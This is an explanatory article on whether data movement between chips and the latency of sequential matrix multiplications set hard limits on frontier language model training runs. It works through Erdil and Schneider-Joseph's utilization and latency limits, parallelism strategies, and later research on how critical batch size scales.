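# Do data movement and latency set a hard limit on the scale of frontier model training?

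## What chips must exchange during a training run

Developers train large language models on clusters of thousands of chips that work in parallel, and each chip needs numbers stored in its own memory or on other chips, which take time to move. If that time grows faster than the useful arithmetic as clusters expand, then beyond some size of training run, extra chips help little or not at all. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that size in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), measuring runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For a three-month run on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used training chip when the paper appeared in November 2024, they found that chips begin to waste a marked share of their capacity above about 2e28 FLOP (2 × 10^28), and that above about 2e31 FLOP, no number of chips can finish the run in three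 months.

These sizes matter because training runs were growing towards them quickly. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil then worked, estimated that training compute grew four to five times a year up to May 2024, and its *Trends in AI* still gave five times a year for frontier language models in November 2026. In a separate Epoch AI breakdown, larger chip counts multiplied training compute by 1.69 a year, longer runs by 1.53 and faster chips by 1.41. Chip count is thus the largest contributor, at about 40%. Its share may have to rise, since Epoch AI also sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. The original Transformer, the 2017 ancestor of today's language models, trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 chips and two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language companion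 to the paper.

### Steps, batches and the size of a run

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. In the forward pass, these lists go through the model's layers in sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying the lists by the weight matrices. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would change the prediction error. The cluster does this for a batch of tokens, often several million, adds up the gradients and adjusts every weight once. This is one gradient step, and the next step starts from the new weights.

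Each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate (a multiplication and an addition, so 2 FLOP) per token in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for a total of 6 FLOP. To find how many tokens a model should see, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla has exactly this ratio, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The ratio stays nearly constant as models grow because the error falls at about the same rate with more parameters as with more data, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

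A model with N parameters therefore needs about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Twice the parameters means four times the compute.

No cluster spends all its time on that arithmetic. Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic capacity that the run uses. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) reached 52% utilization with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips and presented this as a good result.

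### Why small matrices leave a chip idle

Some of the loss occurs inside the chip. An H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second between its arithmetic units and the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, where it stores its numbers. At 8-bit precision, where each number takes one byte, the units can perform about 1e15 multiply-accumulates a second. Keeping them fully occupied requires about 299 multiply-accumulates for every byte moved, a ratio called arithmetic intensity.

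Multiplying two square matrices of side d takes d³ multiply-accumulates and moves 3d² numbers, because two matrices are read in and one is written out. The chip therefore does d/3 multiply-accumulates per number moved. An H100 is fully occupied when this ratio reaches 299, which gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of about 896 for the side of the smallest such matrices. Halving the side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the arithmetic units stand idle half the time. At a side of 90, they work about a tenth of the time. These figures assume that the chip loads the next numbers while it multiplies the current ones, so the slower of the two activities determines the total time. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), usually makes the same assumption.

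Real multiplications are rarely square. One side is the number of tokens and the other two are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For sides of M, K and N, the condition becomes 1/M + 1/K + 1/N ≤ 1/299, so no side can be shorter than about 300, and a side can be that short only if the other two are very long.

Larger runs push towards that floor. Total compute grows with the square of the parameter count, while the arithmetic in a single step grows with parameters times batch size. To meet a fixed deadline, the number of chips must grow as fast as total compute. Unless the batch grows as fast as the model, the number of chips grows faster than the arithmetic in each step, so each chip does less work per step.

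The chips must also combine their results, which requires the second kind of data movement, between chips, over links far slower than memory. In an example network that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe, a chip exchanges 600 billion bytes a second with the seven others in its server and 50 billion with chips elsewhere. How much data a chip has to send depends on how engineers divide the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

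Data parallelism divides the batch among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the tokens, and at the end of the step the copies add up their gradients so that all of them make the same update. Summing one number across n chips takes at least 2(n − 1) messages, with n − 1 needed before any chip can hold the complete sum and another n − 1 to pass it to the rest. In this operation, called an all-reduce, each copy sends about two numbers per parameter per step, however few tokens it has processed. Adding copies therefore gives each one less arithmetic to do but the same quantity of gradients to exchange. For Google's TPU v5p chip, *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a later chapter of the same textbook, calculates that communication takes as long as arithmetic at 2,550 tokens per chip, or 850 if the chip uses its links in all three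 directions. Memory also limits data parallelism. Each parameter needs about 10 bytes once the optimizer's records are included, so a chip with 96 GB holds a full copy of only about 9 billion parameters. A common variant spreads the stored weights over the copies and gathers each layer's weights shortly before use.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices across a group of chips. Each chip multiplies the same tokens by its own slice, and the group must then combine the partial results. Narayanan and colleagues split the first matrix of a block by columns and the second by rows, so the chips exchange nothing between the two, but each Transformer layer still needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Data-parallel transfers can run in the background, but these all-reduces cannot do so as easily because the next layer needs their results. According to the textbook,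 communication becomes the bottleneck for most models somewhere between 8 and 16 chips, and Narayanan and colleagues advise keeping tensor parallelism within a single server. With many more chips, it is better to split the matrices in both directions, because total traffic then grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to successive groups of chips, called stages. It sends very little data, since each token's list of numbers crosses each boundary once going forward and a list of gradients crosses it once going back. Its drawback is idle time. If the whole batch moved through eight stages as one piece, seven would be idle at any moment. Engineers therefore split the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the p stages, which cuts the idle share to (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, that is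 18%. (Narayanan and colleagues give (p − 1)/m, or 22%, for the same delay because they divide by the ideal computing time rather than the total time.) If each group of chips takes two separate runs of layers, so that a microbatch passes through the pipeline twice, the idle share drops to about 10% and the traffic roughly doubles. A 2024 schedule by Qi and colleagues removes the idle time by postponing the gradients of the weights, which no earlier stage needs. It requires at least 2p − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory. But using more microbatches puts fewer tokens in each multiplication, and the number of tokens is one of the three dimensions that cannot fall below about 300 without losing efficiency.

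Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small router picks which experts process each token. Different chips hold different experts, so each token must be sent to the chip that holds its expert. If each token uses one expert per layer, the traffic soon levels off as chips are added, because a token can change chips at most once between layers, and the same transfer can also move it to the next pipeline stage.

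The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's totals for a whole cluster in one gradient step. N is the parameter count, b is the number of tokens in a batch, L is the number of blocks (pairs of matrix multiplications), w and f are the narrow and wide dimensions of the weight matrices, and i is the number of times a microbatch passes through the pipeline. The letters n, t, p and e are the number of ways each method splits the work.

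| Method | What crosses the network | When | Numbers sent per step | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | gradients of all weights | once per step | 2N(n − 1) | 23 trillion |
| Tensor | partial results for every token | after every one or two multiplications | about 8bL√(wft) for large t | 140 trillion |
| Pipeline | token lists and their gradients | at each stage boundary | 2bw(pi − 1) | 0.9 trillion |
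| Expert | token lists and their gradients | between blocks | 2bw(L − 1)(e − 1)/e | none |

The last column applies the formulas to Falcon-180B, an open model without experts. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports 80 layers, a width of 14,848 and batches of about 4.2 million tokens, with 64-way data, 8-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism (64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips). A tensor group of only eight chips cuts the matrices in one direction, so the tensor formula is 4bLw(t − 1). Eight-way tensor parallelism generates about six times the traffic of 64-way data parallelism, which is a good reason to confine it to the fast links inside a server.

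The example also shows why engineers combine the methods. The number of chips is the product of the three degrees of parallelism, while the traffic is the sum of three terms. Data parallelism alone on 4,096 chips would send nearly 1,500 trillion numbers per step, about nine times the combined total, even if a full copy of the model could fit on one chip. Combining the methods is like making a box closer to a cube, which has the least surface for its volume, where the volume is the arithmetic a chip performs and the surface is the data it must move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, if network traffic were the only concern, a cluster 16 times larger should double both its data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple its tensor parallelism.

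### What has to happen in order

Training contains two sequences that none of the four methods shortens. Within a step, each layer must finish processing a token before the next layer can start on it, and the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order. Pipeline parallelism keeps the chips assigned to different layers busy, but each token must still pass through every layer in turn. Between steps, the next batch cannot start until the previous batch has updated the weights.

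Each block contains two matrix multiplications, so a model with L blocks performs 2L in sequence on the forward pass and another 2L on the backward pass. Falcon-180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which requires at least 830,000 steps at its full batch size. Each step had 320 successive multiplications, so the run had roughly 270 million in sequence. Adding chips can shorten each multiplication but can't reduce the number that must happen in sequence, and each has a minimum duration, its latency, of some millionths of a second. This minimum has little effect on current runs, because one multiplication typically takes a chip 1 to 10 thousandths of a second. Latency becomes decisive only when the sequence is so long, or the deadline so tight, that the time available for each multiplication approaches the minimum.

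### The simplified model behind the limits

To calculate with these costs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replace the Transformer with a stack of L blocks, each of which multiplies its input by one matrix that widens it from w to f and another that narrows it back to w. With E experts per block, the model has 2LEwf parameters. They leave out operations on individual numbers, such as normalization, because the arithmetic per token for these grows with the model's width, while for matrix multiplications it grows with the square of the width. They also ignore the conversion of tokens into numbers and back, which happens once per pass, and the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. Ignoring these comparisons has little effect on the total arithmetic when text sequences are much shorter than f, but attention can add data movement that is not included in this simplified model.

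They assume, more generously, that each token goes to exactly one expert and that every expert receives the same number of tokens. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, in practice, traffic between experts typically takes 20 to 60% of training time before engineers optimize it. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the share is around 20% when fast links join all the chips that hold its experts, and 40 to 60% when the traffic has to cross between H100 servers. *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (Cui, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the standard method this traffic grows in proportion to the number of experts each token uses, and that uneven loads add further delay. The paper's alternative design keeps the traffic constant and perfectly balanced and trains up to 1.61 times faster, so the assumption of one expert per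 token and equal loads may be more realistic for future models than for present ones.

The chips in the model never fail and always run at a constant speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures in clusters of a million chips or more to be difficult but probably manageable, and Epoch AI also treats them as an engineering problem. Most traffic in the model, including tensor-parallel transfers, can overlap with computation, although the Google DeepMind textbook counts those transfers among the ones that hold up the next operation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph are stricter than the textbook only about the exchange of gradients, which they assume cannot overlap with arithmetic.

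On balance, the omissions leave out delays that occur in real clusters, so a real run with the same batch size and number of layers should lose efficiency earlier than the model predicts. But nobody knows what batch size or number of layers AI models thousands of times larger will use. These determine the length of the serial chain, and a different guess about either can move both limits by orders of magnitude.

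## How the two limits are calculated

### The latency wall

The latency wall is the easier limit to calculate because neither the speed nor the number of the chips enters into it. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with b tokens in each batch the run takes 20N/b gradient steps. In a model with L blocks, each step contains 4L multiplications in sequence, and each lasts at least as long as its latency, t_L. The run therefore lasts at least (20N/b) × 4L × t_L. If it has to finish within a time t_train, then

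N ≤ b × t_train / (80 × L × t_L)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks, a minimum of 9 microseconds per multiplication and a three-month run, or about 7.9 million seconds. One step then takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. At most 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months, enough to process 8.8 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters, which takes 2e31 FLOP by the formula 120N². Epoch AI repeats the calculation with 120 blocks and gets about 400 trillion parameters and, after rounding, the same 2e31 FLOP.

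The 9 microseconds consist of about 4.5 measured for a matrix multiplication and another 4.5 allowed for the all-reduce over the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed multiplications of many sizes on an A100, the H100's predecessor, with NVIDIA's standard software library. Below a certain size, each multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds however little arithmetic it contained, because starting and finishing the operation takes a fixed amount of time.

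The network allowance of 4.5 microseconds is on the low side. A single message over InfiniBand, the network that usually links servers, takes about 1 microsecond, but an all-reduce among the eight chips of one server typically takes about 10. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a better all-reduce, whose latency does not rise with the number of chips. Epoch AI points out that the latency of one common method grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, although a different network layout could in principle avoid this. With an allowance of 10 microseconds, the same formula puts the wall at about 9e30.

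### Keeping the chips busy costs a factor of nine

A run at the latency wall uses its chips inefficiently. It reaches the minimum of 4L multiplications per step only if nothing delays a token on its way through the layers, which requires chips to be idle and ready when the token arrives. High utilization requires a queue of work at every chip, which makes each step longer.

For this queue, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the schedule introduced in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi et al., 2024), which postpones computing the weight gradients. With one pipeline stage per block, the schedule needs about 2L microbatches to remove all idle time.

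Counting multiplications gives the added latency. A chip performs six for each microbatch: two in the forward pass, two for the gradients it sends back and two for the gradients of its weights. With 2L microbatches, that makes 12L multiplications per step instead of 4L. Each step takes at least three times as long, so the largest model that can finish training in three months has a third of the parameters and uses a ninth of the compute. The latency bound for a busy cluster is therefore about 3e30 FLOP.

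### The smallest piece of work worth giving to a server

In practice, a cluster of H100s loses efficiency well below 3e30, because its multiplications have to last much longer than 9 microseconds. The utilization limit depends on how small a multiplication can get before the network or the memory slows it down.

Suppose that each server holds a square piece of a weight matrix with side d and multiplies it by q tokens at a time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight chips as if it were one large chip, since the links between servers are the tightest constraint. A matrix of w × f numbers yields wf/d² pieces, and there are L pipeline stages. The batch supplies enough tokens for b/(2Lq) copies of the model, because each copy needs 2L microbatches of q tokens. Multiplying the three numbers together, and using N = 2Lwf for a model without experts, gives the size of the largest efficient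 cluster:

servers = b × N / (4 × L × d² × q)

If each server performs C multiply-accumulates a second, this cluster performs servers × C × t_train of them by the deadline. The run needs 60N², the equivalent of 120N² FLOP. Setting the two equal gives

N = b × C × t_train / (240 × L × d² × q)

One multiplication takes time d²q/C. The formula is therefore the latency formula with 240 in place of 80, for the busy schedule, and the duration of the shortest efficient multiplication in place of t_L.

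Network bandwidth sets d. For each microbatch, a server performs 6d²q multiply-accumulates and receives about 8dq numbers in four all-reduces. Arithmetic grows with d² and traffic with d, so a larger piece needs less communication per unit of arithmetic. Arithmetic and communication take the same time when d = 4C/(3B), where B is how many numbers the server can receive per second.

Memory bandwidth sets a minimum for q. The server keeps a running total of the gradient for every weight in its main memory. For each microbatch, it reads the total, adds to it and writes it back. It therefore moves one number in each direction for every q multiply-accumulates, so q has to be at least C divided by the memory bandwidth in one direction.

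For the DGX H100, NVIDIA's server with eight H100s, C is 3.96e15 at 16-bit precision. NVIDIA's datasheet lists eight InfiniBand connections of 400 gigabits a second, which together carry 2e11 16-bit numbers a second each way. This makes d about 26,400. The memory can move 6.7e12 numbers a second each way, so q is 591. One multiplication of this size takes 104 microseconds, more than eleven times the latency minimum. The formula gives about 12.7 trillion parameters and 2e28 FLOP.

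The cluster for this run would have 100 pipeline stages, 91 pieces per weight matrix and 34 copies of the model. That is roughly 307,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s. The formula leaves out the time needed to exchange gradients at the end of each step, but on these figures that would add only about 14 milliseconds to a 125-millisecond step.

| Server | Arithmetic (MAC/s) | Network (numbers/s) | Memory (numbers/s) | d | q | One multiplication | Limit |
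|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (V100) | 5.0e14 | 2.5e10 | 1.8e12 | 26,700 | 278 | 395 µs | 1e27 FLOP |
| DGX A100 | 1.25e15 | 1.0e11 | 3.1e12 | 16,700 | 401 | 90 µs | 3e28 FLOP |
| DGX H100 | 3.96e15 | 2.0e11 | 6.7e12 | 26,400 | 591 | 104 µs | 2e28 FLOP |

All the figures are Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's except the time for one multiplication, which follows from them. Bandwidths are for one direction.

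### Why the faster chip has the lower limit

The H100 came after the A100 and is better in every column that describes hardware, yet its limit is lower. Substituting the expressions for d and q into the formula for the limit shows why. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not write the result in this form, but it follows from their equations:

limit ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴

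Network bandwidth doubled from the A100 server to the H100 server, which raises the limit 16-fold. Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.2, which raises the limit by another factor of nearly 5. But arithmetic became 3.2 times faster, which lowers the limit by the fourth power of 3.2, or about 100. Together, these changes lower the limit by about a quarter.

A cluster of H100s beyond its limit can still finish a large run before an equal number of A100s, because the limit marks only the point where a chip starts to waste a share of its capacity, and the H100 has much more capacity. The rearranged formula applies only while the weights sit in main memory. If the links between servers are fast enough, as in NVIDIA's SuperPOD configuration, the weights can fit into the small, fast memory on the processors, and latency then becomes the tighter constraint.

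Beyond the utilization limit, additional chips still speed up the run, but each one adds less speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips run at half the utilization and do four times the work in the same time. Once latency is the bottleneck, utilization falls in inverse proportion to the number of chips, so adding chips no longer speeds up the run.

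### The full simulator

The formulas treat one bottleneck at a time, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a simulator that combines the bottlenecks. For a run of a given size, it first calculates the model's shape and batch size. It then searches for the smallest cluster that can finish the run within three months, trying every way of dividing the work among data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. The search also covers how to split each method between the fast links inside a server and the slower network outside.

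The simulator estimates how long a gradient step takes under each arrangement. The time for a multiplication on one chip is a fixed startup time plus the time of the slowest operation, which is either the arithmetic or a transfer between two levels of the chip's memory. Network traffic that can overlap with arithmetic adds time only if it takes longer than the arithmetic. The simulator then adds idle pipeline time, network latency and the time for traffic that cannot overlap. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also measured how much each chip slows down when hot and lowered the datasheet speeds accordingly.

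The simulator's batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, from about 4 million tokens at 3e23 FLOP to 27 million at 2e28. The number of blocks grows at nearly the same rate. The formulas use only the ratio of batch size to number of blocks, which stays close to the 40,000 tokens per block in the hand calculation.

Utilization declines gradually, so the limit has to be defined by a threshold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit at the run size where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain on its own.

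| Chip | Models without experts | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3e27 FLOP | 2e27 FLOP |
| A100 | 3e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |
| H100 | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |

For models without experts, the simulator's limit agrees with the formula's on the A100 and the H100 and is three times higher on the V100. This is good evidence that the short derivation identifies the right bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about real clusters, because both calculations rely on the same guesses about batch size and depth. A direct test would need millions of chips. The results for mixture-of-experts models are even less certain because they also depend on how the number of experts grows with the model and how much larger a batch the experts allow.

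In the simulator, the best way to divide the work depends on the bottleneck. A shortage of memory bandwidth favours tensor parallelism. A shortage of network bandwidth favours pipeline parallelism in small clusters and tensor parallelism in large ones. When latency dominates, data parallelism does best because it incurs the network's latency only twice per batch, while tensor parallelism incurs it several times per layer.

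Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, used the same simulator to estimate how large a run would have been possible on the GTX 580. Two of these graphics cards were used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, in under a week. The estimated limit for a three-month run was 1e26 FLOP, which they describe as a model as big as GPT-4. It would have taken 16 million cards, at a cost of about $5 billion, with 1,024-way data, 512-way tensor and 32-way pipeline parallelism. Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess the card's latencies, so the figure is rough. Still, it suggests that in 2012 money limited training runs long before data movement would have. It also suggests that the limit rose about 200-fold between the GTX 580 and the H100, while the arithmetic speed of a chip rose about 600-fold (partly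 because the H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the older one for 32-bit).

### How much the answers depend on the inputs

Both limits vary with the square of b × t_train / L, so doubling the batch or halving the number of blocks quadruples them. The utilization limit also varies with the fourth power of network bandwidth. If the links between H100 servers delivered 20% less than their datasheet bandwidth, this limit would drop from 2e28 to about 8e27. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph claim accuracy only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

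Redoing the derivations with a different number of training tokens per parameter shows that both limits are inversely proportional to that number, so they are five times lower at 100 tokens per parameter than at 20. Developers often train on more than 20 because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Training on fewer than 20 would raise the limits, but Epoch AI considers this an implausible way to avoid them, since it gets less capability from the same compute.

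Training time is the easiest input for a developer to change. Extending a run from three months to nine raises both limits ninefold, to about 2e29 and 2e32 FLOP. The extra time allows a model with three times the parameters, and its larger weight matrices provide enough work for three times as many servers, each running three times as long.

But long runs also have a drawback, which is that they tie the developer to older chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants the most compute by a certain date. Waiting makes better chips available but leaves less time to use them. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the best length for the run is 1/g years. If the run is shorter, the lost training time outweighs the gain from newer chips, and if it is longer, the extra time doesn't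 make up for using older ones.

If only hardware improves, g is 0.281 and the best run length is about 3.6 years. Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait, which shortens the best length to 9.1 months. If algorithms also improve, it falls to 6.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues also calculated a best length of 10.2 months for a developer that adds new chips during the run and so has no reason to wait for a larger budget. Epoch AI later updated the growth rates and estimated the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

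That interval corresponds to limits 4 to 22 times higher than those for three months of training. Developers have already used part of this increase by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects it to reach the economic maximum around 2027. While that growth lasts, both limits roughly double each year, but training compute has been growing about fivefold a year.

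## Larger batches, fewer layers and sparser models

Both limits rise with the square of the ratio of tokens per batch to the number of blocks. Increasing the batch size tenfold with the same number of blocks therefore raises the latency wall a hundredfold, from 2e31 to 2e33 FLOP.

If this ratio rises as models grow, the effect compounds, because a higher limit allows a larger run, which can use a larger batch, which raises the limit again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the effect for a ratio that grows as compute to some power α, starting from a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 blocks at 3e23 FLOP. A limit that is X times this starting compute with a fixed ratio becomes X^(1/(1 − 2α)) times the starting compute with a growing one. An α of 0.1 raises the utilization limit 16-fold, and an α of 0.2 raises it about 1,600-fold. At an α of 0.5 there is no limit, because the ratio grows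 as fast as the number of training tokens.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

Developers can't enlarge the batch freely because a batch is only a sample of the training text. The gradient it yields is an estimate, and once the estimate is accurate, more tokens hardly improve it. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that one step at batch size b reduces the loss by

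maximum reduction / (1 + noise scale / b)

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step, so the run needs about half as many steps and almost no extra data. When the batch equals the noise scale, each step makes half as much progress as it would with an arbitrarily large batch. In this theory, the noise scale is the critical batch size. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

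McCandlish and colleagues also observed that the noise scale rises as the loss falls. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's explanation is that detecting a model's remaining errors takes more samples as its predictions get closer to the true distribution of text. They infer that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that better training could remove. In Chinchilla-style training, the reducible loss falls with about the sixth root of compute, so the critical batch size should grow as compute^(1/6), doubling with every 64-fold increase in compute.

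Larger models also have more layers, which nearly cancels this growth. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew as parameters^0.27, or compute^0.135, which leaves an α of only 0.03. With these growth rates, Epoch AI estimates that the latency wall is at about 7e31 FLOP.

### How fast the usable batch grows

Other estimates of batch growth are much higher. In a law DeepSeek published in 2024, the batch size that gives the lowest loss grows as compute^0.33. In the simulator, this law moves the utilization limit from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP, while the closed formula moves it by only about three orders of magnitude. Different starting points probably explain most of the gap. The formula starts from a batch of 4 million tokens for a 3e23 FLOP run and changes only the growth rate, but DeepSeek's law (0.292 × compute^0.3271) gives 14 million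 tokens at that size. Starting from 14 million, the formula gives a limit of about 1e33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek scenario rather optimistic and note that DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the critical batch size directly. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with batches of 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens and counted the steps each run needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs no more than 20% extra data. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the critical batch size rose from 380,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

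The larger models had also seen more data, so Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data. When they trained every model towards a loss set by 3.07 billion tokens of data, the critical batch size hardly depended on model size (parameters^0.087). When they kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from 0.28 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount, the critical batch size grew about as fast as before. They also argue theoretically that, beyond a certain width, wider networks train in nearly the same way and so do not benefit from larger batches. Their law for the critical batch size, converted to tokens, is 17.75 × tokens^0.47. Epoch AI put this law into the simulator and found that utilization starts to fall at about 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28.

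### Later measurements

Later experiments also suggest that data matters more than model size, but they disagree about whether the growth continues. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, from various points in their training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller ones. This batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens, with a similar curve for both models.

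These measurements also weaken the case for the sixth root, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from gradient noise. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size, and in the 7B model the two didn't follow the same trend. The 2018 theory assumes plain gradient descent, but developers use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of each weight's update.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the 1B model with a batch that doubled twice, from 4 million to 17 million tokens. This took 43% fewer steps than a constant batch of 4 million and ended at a slightly lower loss (2.543 against 2.549), although the model did slightly worse on a measure based on question-answering tasks. A constant batch of 17 million was too large for the early part of training, but compared with the constant 4 million it took 75% fewer serial steps and raised the final loss by only 0.002,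 to 2.551.

The plateau is less encouraging, because models would keep getting deeper while the batch size stayed the same. But each test ran for only about 60 steps at the largest batch size, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests could give higher values.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the best batch size kept rising as the loss fell. They trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. They kept the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, constant after a short warmup, as many developers now do for most of a run. The loss curves crossed, and late in training the larger batches needed less data to reach a given loss, because at a constant learning rate the noise in small batches eventually stops the loss from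 falling. In the 2018 theory, by contrast, a larger batch always needs more data.

They also trained Qwen3 models with a batch that grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens, and obtained lower loss and better benchmark scores than with a constant 4 million. However, because the batches start small, this schedule takes about 12% more serial steps over 500 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues (2025) published a much larger set of experiments, with about 3,000 runs that took nearly a million GPU-hours. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) uses these runs to fit a formula in which the loss is a constant plus three terms. One term shrinks as the number of parameters grows, one as the batch size grows, and one as the number of steps grows. For a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the formula gives the lowest loss at a batch size of 0.667 × tokens^0.566. It also reproduces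 Zhang and colleagues' result that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly on model size.

Schaipp's law gives the batch size with the lowest loss, which is smaller than the largest tolerable one. Batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute span roughly a factor of four, so a developer could probably use twice the optimum while wasting little compute. A 2025 law by Bergsma and colleagues, which Schaipp lists for comparison, is less steep. Its batch size grows only as tokens^0.383, or compute^0.19, barely faster than the sixth root of compute.

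The table shows the results of applying the closed formulas to these laws, assuming depth grows as in the Chinchilla models. The formulas start from the fixed-ratio limits of 2e28 and 2e31 FLOP.

| Batch size | Grows as | At 3e23 FLOP | At 2e28 FLOP | Utilization limit | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau in OLMo | constant | 17 million | 17 million | 2e28 | 4e30 |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | compute^0.17 | 4 million | 27 million | 4e28 | 7e31 |
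| Zhang and colleagues | compute^0.24 | 8 million | 105 million | 2e30 | 9e33 |
| Schaipp | compute^0.28 | 4 million | 96 million | 2e30 | 4e34 |
| DeepSeek | compute^0.33 | 14 million | 530 million | 1e33 | 9e37 |

The available simulator results for the utilization limit agree with the table to within a factor of three. The laws are far less certain, because a run of 2e28 FLOP would use 258 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times the data and 100 million times the compute of Zhang and colleagues' largest standard run.

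Extrapolating this far turns small errors in the exponent into large errors in batch size. When Schaipp fitted the best batch sizes in Li and colleagues' data directly, leaving out the largest data budget for each model size lowered the exponent from 0.584 to 0.468. At 258 trillion tokens, this shrinks the batch from 123 million tokens to 35 million, which changes the limits more than tenfold. Zhang and colleagues also published laws for batches that need 10% and 50% extra data. At 258 trillion tokens, these give 115 million tokens for the 10% batch and 78 million for the 50% batch, although tolerating more extra data should allow a larger batch.

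Batch size growth with roughly the square root of the data has the best support, because Zhang and colleagues and Schaipp found similar exponents in different experiments. That growth would put the utilization limit near 2e30 FLOP. But if the plateau in the OLMo models is permanent, the limit stays at about 2e28 FLOP.

### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

Most of this evidence comes from Adam and its variant AdamW. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought optimizers that use the curvature of the loss might allow much larger batches, but were unsure whether such methods would ever be practical for frontier runs. Developers have since adopted Muon, a 2024 optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out its update so that no direction dominates.

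*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on a mixture-of-experts model trained on a trillion tokens. The model has 72 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with twice the batch size, and it avoided sudden spikes. Doubling the batch size raises both limits at least fourfold.

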